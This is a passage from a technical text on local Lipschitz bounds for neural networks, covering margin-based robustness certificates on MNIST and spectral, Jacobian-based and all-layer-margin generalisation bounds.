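In the network ReLU(3x_1) − ReLU(4x_1 + 5x_2), both neurons are on at (1, 1), so g = (1, −1) and ‖g‖ = 1.41. The singular values of W_1 are 2.24 and 6.71, so the regional constant is between 3.16 and 9.49, and its exact value is 5.10.

If the normalised bias updates stay below φ late in training and σ_max stays below β, the regional constants at the training points are at most βφ, with a probability that approaches 1 as training continues. Unlike the product bound, this formula does not contain the depth, but φ is measured and will be larger if extra layers make the network steeper. In their main experiments, Loukas and colleagues varied task difficulty instead of depth, training networks to fit waves of increasing frequency and to classify images with more and more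 wrong labels. The harder tasks produced longer bias trajectories, as the theory predicts for steeper functions.

The Jacobian in a region without training points can sometimes be bounded using the Jacobians at training inputs. The Jacobian is a sum over paths that pass through one neuron in each hidden layer, and a path contributes only if all its neurons are active. Suppose k training inputs share no active paths, and their active paths together are exactly those active at a new input. Then the new Jacobian is the sum of the k known ones, and its norm is at most k times the largest of theirs. To cover every possible activation pattern this way, the training set needs at least as many points as there are paths, which is N^L for L hidden layers of N neurons. For the five-layer networks of Khromov and Singh, that is 64^5, or about a billion, compared with 4,000 training examples.

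Loukas and colleagues weaken this requirement for networks trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. The random switching shows how the network behaves with fewer paths open. Under several conditions on the training, they can estimate the global constant to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The strongest condition is that every path open at any input is also open at some training input. This fails if a new input opens a path through a neuron that no training example turns on. The tent in the previous argument uses such a neuron.

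## Local bounds in robustness certificates and generalisation theory

Robustness certificates and bounds on test error need different local constants, because an attacker can exploit a steep region that inputs almost never reach, even though that region barely affects average error. A certificate needs an upper bound that holds throughout a ball around one input, whereas a bound on test error can use Jacobian norms measured at the training inputs, if these norms are rarely larger at unseen inputs.

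### The margin certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Its margin m at an input x is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Let C be the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the map from inputs to scores, and move x by δ. The gap between the chosen class y and another class j is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the gap changes by at most √2 times the change in the scores, which is at most √2 C‖δ‖. Since the gap is at least m to begin with, the classifier keeps its answer as long as

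‖δ‖ < m / (√2 C).

Xu and Sivaranjani use this rule and cite Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) for it. Luo and colleagues prove a general version for other norms. The factor √2 becomes 2 if C measures the largest change in any single score, and 1 if it measures the sum of the absolute changes. Doubling every score doubles both m and C, so the certified radius does not depend on the scale of the scores.

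The rule can certify a radius far smaller than the true one. If two classes have scores 10x + 1 and 10x, the margin is 1 everywhere, so the predicted class never changes. But the Lipschitz constant C is 10√2, so the certified radius is only 0.05. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores would avoid this loss, because the difference is always 1.

Overestimating C shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. One of Xu and Sivaranjani's MNIST networks has a product bound of 236.4. With a margin of 2, this bound certifies a radius of 2/(√2 × 236.4), or about 0.006.

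### Choosing the ball

A local constant C(r) covers only inputs within distance r of x, so the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/(√2 C(r)). Reducing r lowers C(r), which raises the second number, but it also tightens the limit that r itself places on the certified radius. The table shows this tradeoff for one test input of the same network, with a margin of about 0.50.

| Radius r of the ball | Bound C(r) | m/(√2 C(r)) | Certified radius |
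|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 59.96 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| 1/32 | 49.85 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 1/64 | 38.31 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| 1/128 | 17.84 | 0.0199 | 0.0078 |
| 1/256 | 8.11 | 0.0437 | 0.0039 |

The product bound certifies 0.0015 for this input. The best local result is 0.0092, from the ball of radius 1/64. A radius between 1/128 and 1/64 might give a better result, since the two limits cross in that range.

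### The MNIST experiment

The network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons and was trained with a penalty on the norm of its Jacobian. Its activation is ELU, which replaces a negative number z with e^z − 1, so the network cannot be divided into affine regions. Xu and Sivaranjani's semidefinite method still applies because the slope of ELU lies between 0 and 1.

They computed local bounds at 20 test points for eight radii from 1/2 to 1/256, and kept the largest certified radius for each point. The mean certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the mean of 0.00199 from the product bound. The gain for individual points ranged from a factor of 4.8 to 32, and was largest for the point with the smallest margin.

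Locality accounts for the smaller part of this improvement. At radius 1/2, all 20 points have the same bound of 59.96. Using that bound everywhere would give a mean radius of 0.00785, which is 3.94 times the result from the product bound. This gain comes from how the semidefinite method accounts for the way successive layers fit together. Using smaller balls contributes the remaining factor of 1.56.

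Xu and Sivaranjani also trained a network of the same shape without the Jacobian penalty. They attacked both networks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps within a ball to search for a misclassified input. The bounds below are averages over the 20 points, and the failure rates are for the whole test set.

| Radius | Mean bound, standard training | Mean bound, Jacobian penalty | Failures, standard training | Failures, Jacobian penalty |
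|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The ratio of the standard network's bound to the other network's is largest for the smallest balls. It is 2.4 at radius 1/256 and 1.3 at radius 1/2.

Even the improved certified radii are probably much smaller than the true robust radii. With the Jacobian penalty, the attack failed on about 96% of the test set at radius 1/2, which is 41 times the mean certified radius. A failed attack does not prove that no misclassified input exists, so the true share of inputs that are robust at that radius lies between the share the certificates guarantee and about 96%.

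Locality can matter much more in deeper networks. For the random network with 29 hidden layers in the section on certified bounds, the product bound is 3.07 × 10^10, while the local bound on a ball of radius 1/25 is 0.0090. With a margin of 0.001, the product bound would certify a radius of about 2 × 10^−14. The local bound would give 0.08, but it holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius would be 1/25.

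### The product in bounds on test error

In generalisation theory, the product of layer norms measures how much a network could overfit. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, consider networks without biases and define the spectral complexity

R = ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ... ‖W_(L+1)‖ × (Σ (a_l/‖W_l‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here a_l is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_l − M_l, where M_l is a reference matrix fixed in advance. It can be zero for an ordinary network or the identity for a residual one. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

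test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + O(BR / (γ√n)),

up to logarithmic factors and a small term that does not depend on the weights. B is the root mean square length of the training inputs.

The first factor of R is the product bound, and the second grows only like (L + 1)^(3/2) if the layers are alike. If every matrix has norm 2, each additional layer doubles the product bound. Because the error term falls like 1/√n, offsetting that doubling requires four times as much data, and offsetting ten more layers requires about a million times as much.

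The product comes from the proof, which replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. The resulting error in one layer passes through all the later layers, and the proof allows for each of them stretching it by its full norm. The bound of Sonoda and colleagues, described in the section on growth with depth, contains only the logarithm of that stretch, but it also depends on the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues wanted a bound in which the numbers of parameters and layers appear explicitly only in logarithms.

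Their experiments used AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. The product of norms kept growing during training, even after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed that growth. Margins normalised by R were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, so the measure tracked the difficulty of the task. The experiments did not compare networks of different depths, so they do not test whether the exponential dependence on depth is real.

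Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, cite lower bounds showing that standard techniques cannot avoid the product of the layer norms when the bound is based only on those norms. A set of networks defined by layer norms alone includes networks whose layers all stretch the same direction, so a bound for the whole set must cover them. A smaller bound requires information about what the network does to the data.

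### Jacobians between layers

One source of such information is the Jacobian from one layer to a later one. For a ReLU network, the matrix that carries a small change in the numbers entering layer j to the numbers entering layer l is

W_l D_(l−1) W_(l−1) ... W_(j+1) D_j,

with the masks taken at a particular training input. Its norm reflects both the neurons that are off and the mismatch between the directions that successive layers stretch.

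The alternating layers diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) from the section on layer norms show the difference. Let L be even, and let the two outputs be the scores of two classes. The input (2, 1) gets scores 2 and 1, so its margin is 1. The layer outputs alternate between (4, ½) and (2, 1), and the Jacobian between any two layers has norm at most 2. These numbers are the same at every depth, while the product of the layer norms is 2^L.

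Wei and Ma prove a bound that is polynomial in such quantities. Let r be the number of weight matrices, σ the largest norm of any Jacobian between layers, and t the largest length of any input or hidden vector, all measured on the training data. For networks with smooth activations that classify every training example correctly with margin γ, the main part of their simplified bound is proportional to

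(σ/γ + r³σ²) t / √n,

times a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights. It assumes that σ and t are at least 1.

The polynomial is smaller than the product of norms only at sufficient depth. With σ = 2, r³σ² is 4,000 for ten matrices, while the product of ten norms of 2 is 1,024. For 30 matrices, the polynomial is 108,000 and the product is about 10^9. The advantage also requires σ to grow slowly with depth. Wei and Ma attribute the unusual powers of σ mostly to the simplification of their full theorem, which treats the Jacobian between each pair of layers separately.

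### What the measurements show

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, prove a related bound for ReLU networks. They add Gaussian noise to the trained weights and ask how much noise the network tolerates before its behaviour on the training data changes. If it tolerates noise of standard deviation σ*, the error term is of order

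(L + 1) × (distance of the weights from their initial values) / (σ*√n).

The tolerance depends on five terms. In networks of width N, 1/σ* is proportional to √N times the largest of them, up to logarithms. Four combine the norms of Jacobians between layers, the lengths of hidden vectors, the weights and the margin. The fifth depends on how close the neurons are to switching. For hidden layer l, it is

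Σ ζ_(l,j) α_(j−1) / (√N γ_l), summed over j = 1, ..., l.

Here α_(j−1) is the largest length of the vector entering layer j, and ζ_(l,j) is the length of the longest row of the Jacobian from layer j to layer l. The last quantity, γ_l, is the smallest absolute value that any neuron in layer l receives at any training input. (The printed definition uses the neuron's output, which would make γ_l zero whenever a neuron is off, but the accompanying text refers to the pre-activation.)

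Nagarajan and Kolter measured the terms in MNIST networks of varying depth with 40 neurons per layer.

| Quantity | Measured size | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four terms without γ_l | typically 1 to 100 | 1.57 |
| Comparable term with the product of norms | up to 10^3 or 10^5 | 2.15 |
| Fifth term, ignoring the half of each layer's neurons closest to switching | about 10^2 | not stated |
| Fifth term, ignoring the 5% of training inputs closest to a switch | about 10^4 | not stated |
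| Fifth term in full | orders of magnitude larger | not stated |

The term in the second row contains the product, the largest input length and the number of layers, and it is divided by the margin. The terms based on Jacobians are smaller and grow more slowly, but they still grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.57 per layer. Over ten layers, that is a factor of about 90, compared with about 2,100 for the product term.

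Because of the fifth term, the complete bound was orders of magnitude larger than the older ones at moderate depth. But it grows more slowly with depth, gaining a factor of ten on them about every seven layers, and with 27 hidden layers it was the smallest of the bounds compared. The version that ignores 5% of the training inputs could be the smallest with as few as seven hidden layers if it were valid, but neither reduced version is a theorem.

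### Why closeness to a boundary enters

An input lies on a region boundary when some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, so γ_l is small if some training input lies close to a boundary. Within a region, the distance to a neuron's boundary is the absolute value of its pre-activation divided by the norm of that pre-activation's gradient. Noise in the weights shifts the boundaries. If no neuron switches at a given input, the masks stay fixed and the noise passes through a known product of matrices. The proof relies on this calculation, so it permits only noise too weak to switch any neuron at any training input.

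This condition is severe because γ_l is a minimum over every pre-activation in the layer, and a layer of 40 neurons has 2.4 million of them on MNIST's 60,000 training images. If they followed a standard Gaussian distribution, the smallest in absolute value would be about 5 × 10^−7. This minimum would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the training set grew, while the bound divides only by √n. More data could therefore make the guarantee worse when the fifth term dominates.

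### Carrying good behaviour over to unseen inputs

Small Jacobians at the training inputs do not guarantee small ones elsewhere, as we saw with the narrow tent in the previous section. Proving a theorem about test error therefore requires showing that unseen inputs rarely fall where the Jacobian is large, and both groups devote much of their proofs to this step.

Nagarajan and Kolter work through the network from the early layers upwards. If the conditions on the early layers hold at most unseen inputs, noise in the weights has little effect on the next layer at those inputs, which lets them transfer that layer's condition from the training data to unseen data. Each transfer adds error, so the number of layers appears as a factor in the bound. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, explains why this argument is less loose than earlier ones. The proof fixes an input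 and requires most noise to be harmless there, while earlier proofs required the same noise to be harmless at every input at once.

Wei and Ma change the loss function instead. Let z be a loss between 0 and 1, and let each condition on a Jacobian or a hidden vector have a switch. The switch equals 1 while the quantity is within its limit κ, falls linearly to 0 as the quantity rises to 2κ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The new loss is

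1 + (z − 1) × (product of all the switches).

An example with loss z = 0.2 keeps that loss if every condition holds. If one switch is at ½, the loss rises to 0.6, and if any switch is at 0, it rises to 1. The new loss equals the old one on the training data, where all the conditions hold, and is never smaller elsewhere. An upper bound on the average new loss is therefore also an upper bound on the average old loss.

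The change also makes the loss a constant 1 wherever the network is too steep. Wei and Ma add a switch for the Jacobian between every pair of layers, because switches for the steepness of the final loss alone might themselves change abruptly. The resulting function's worst-case Lipschitz constant is polynomial in the limits, so standard counting arguments apply.

Wei and Ma avoid γ_l by using smooth activations. A small change in a neuron's input changes a smooth activation's slope only slightly, whereas ReLU's slope can jump from 0 to 1. They also sketch a version of their argument for ReLU, where the dependence on small pre-activations returns.

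### A margin that covers every layer

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, removed γ_l from the bound for ReLU networks by changing the definition of the margin. They add a disturbance to the output of every layer, scaled by the length of the vector entering that layer. The all-layer margin is the smallest total disturbance that changes the classifier's answer, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. For a linear classifier on inputs of length 1, it equals the usual margin.

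If someone replaces one layer with a slightly different one, a disturbance at that layer can exactly cancel the difference. The all-layer margin therefore changes by no more than the size of the replacement, however steep the later layers are. With all-layer margins m_i at the n training examples, and every example classified correctly, the test error is at most of order

(sum of the layers' complexities) / √n × √(average of 1/m_i²),

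up to logarithms and smaller terms. The complexities add up over the layers instead of multiplying.

Computing the margin m_i exactly means finding the smallest disturbance that changes the answer, which is probably infeasible for a deep network. A gradient search finds some such disturbance, but its size is only an upper bound on m_i, and a guarantee needs a lower bound. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma prove a lower bound in terms of Jacobian norms, hidden vector lengths and the usual margin. Their bound uses the values of all three at the same example, whereas the earlier bounds combine the worst value of each over the whole training set. For ReLU, they leave the result in terms of the all-layer margin itself.

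The idea was useful in training even without a computed guarantee. Wei and Ma trained image classifiers to withstand disturbances applied to many layers at once. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the error of a 16-layer residual network from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when 20% of the training labels were random. These are the best validation errors from single runs.

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they control the gap between training and test error for a whole set of networks at once. Nagarajan's thesis gives examples of overparameterised learning problems in which every bound of this kind is too weak to be useful, and instead estimates test error from unlabelled data. In 2026, Shi and colleagues avoided the exponential factor in a different way, by penalising the refined norm product described in the section on growth with depth.

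Wei and Ma's 2021 paper also bounds the error under attack, again for smooth activations. The theorem has the same form, but it uses the worst value of each combination of Jacobian norms, vector lengths and margin over a neighbourhood of the training example. Evaluating the bound rigorously would therefore require certified local bounds on the Jacobians between layers, not just measurements at the training inputs.
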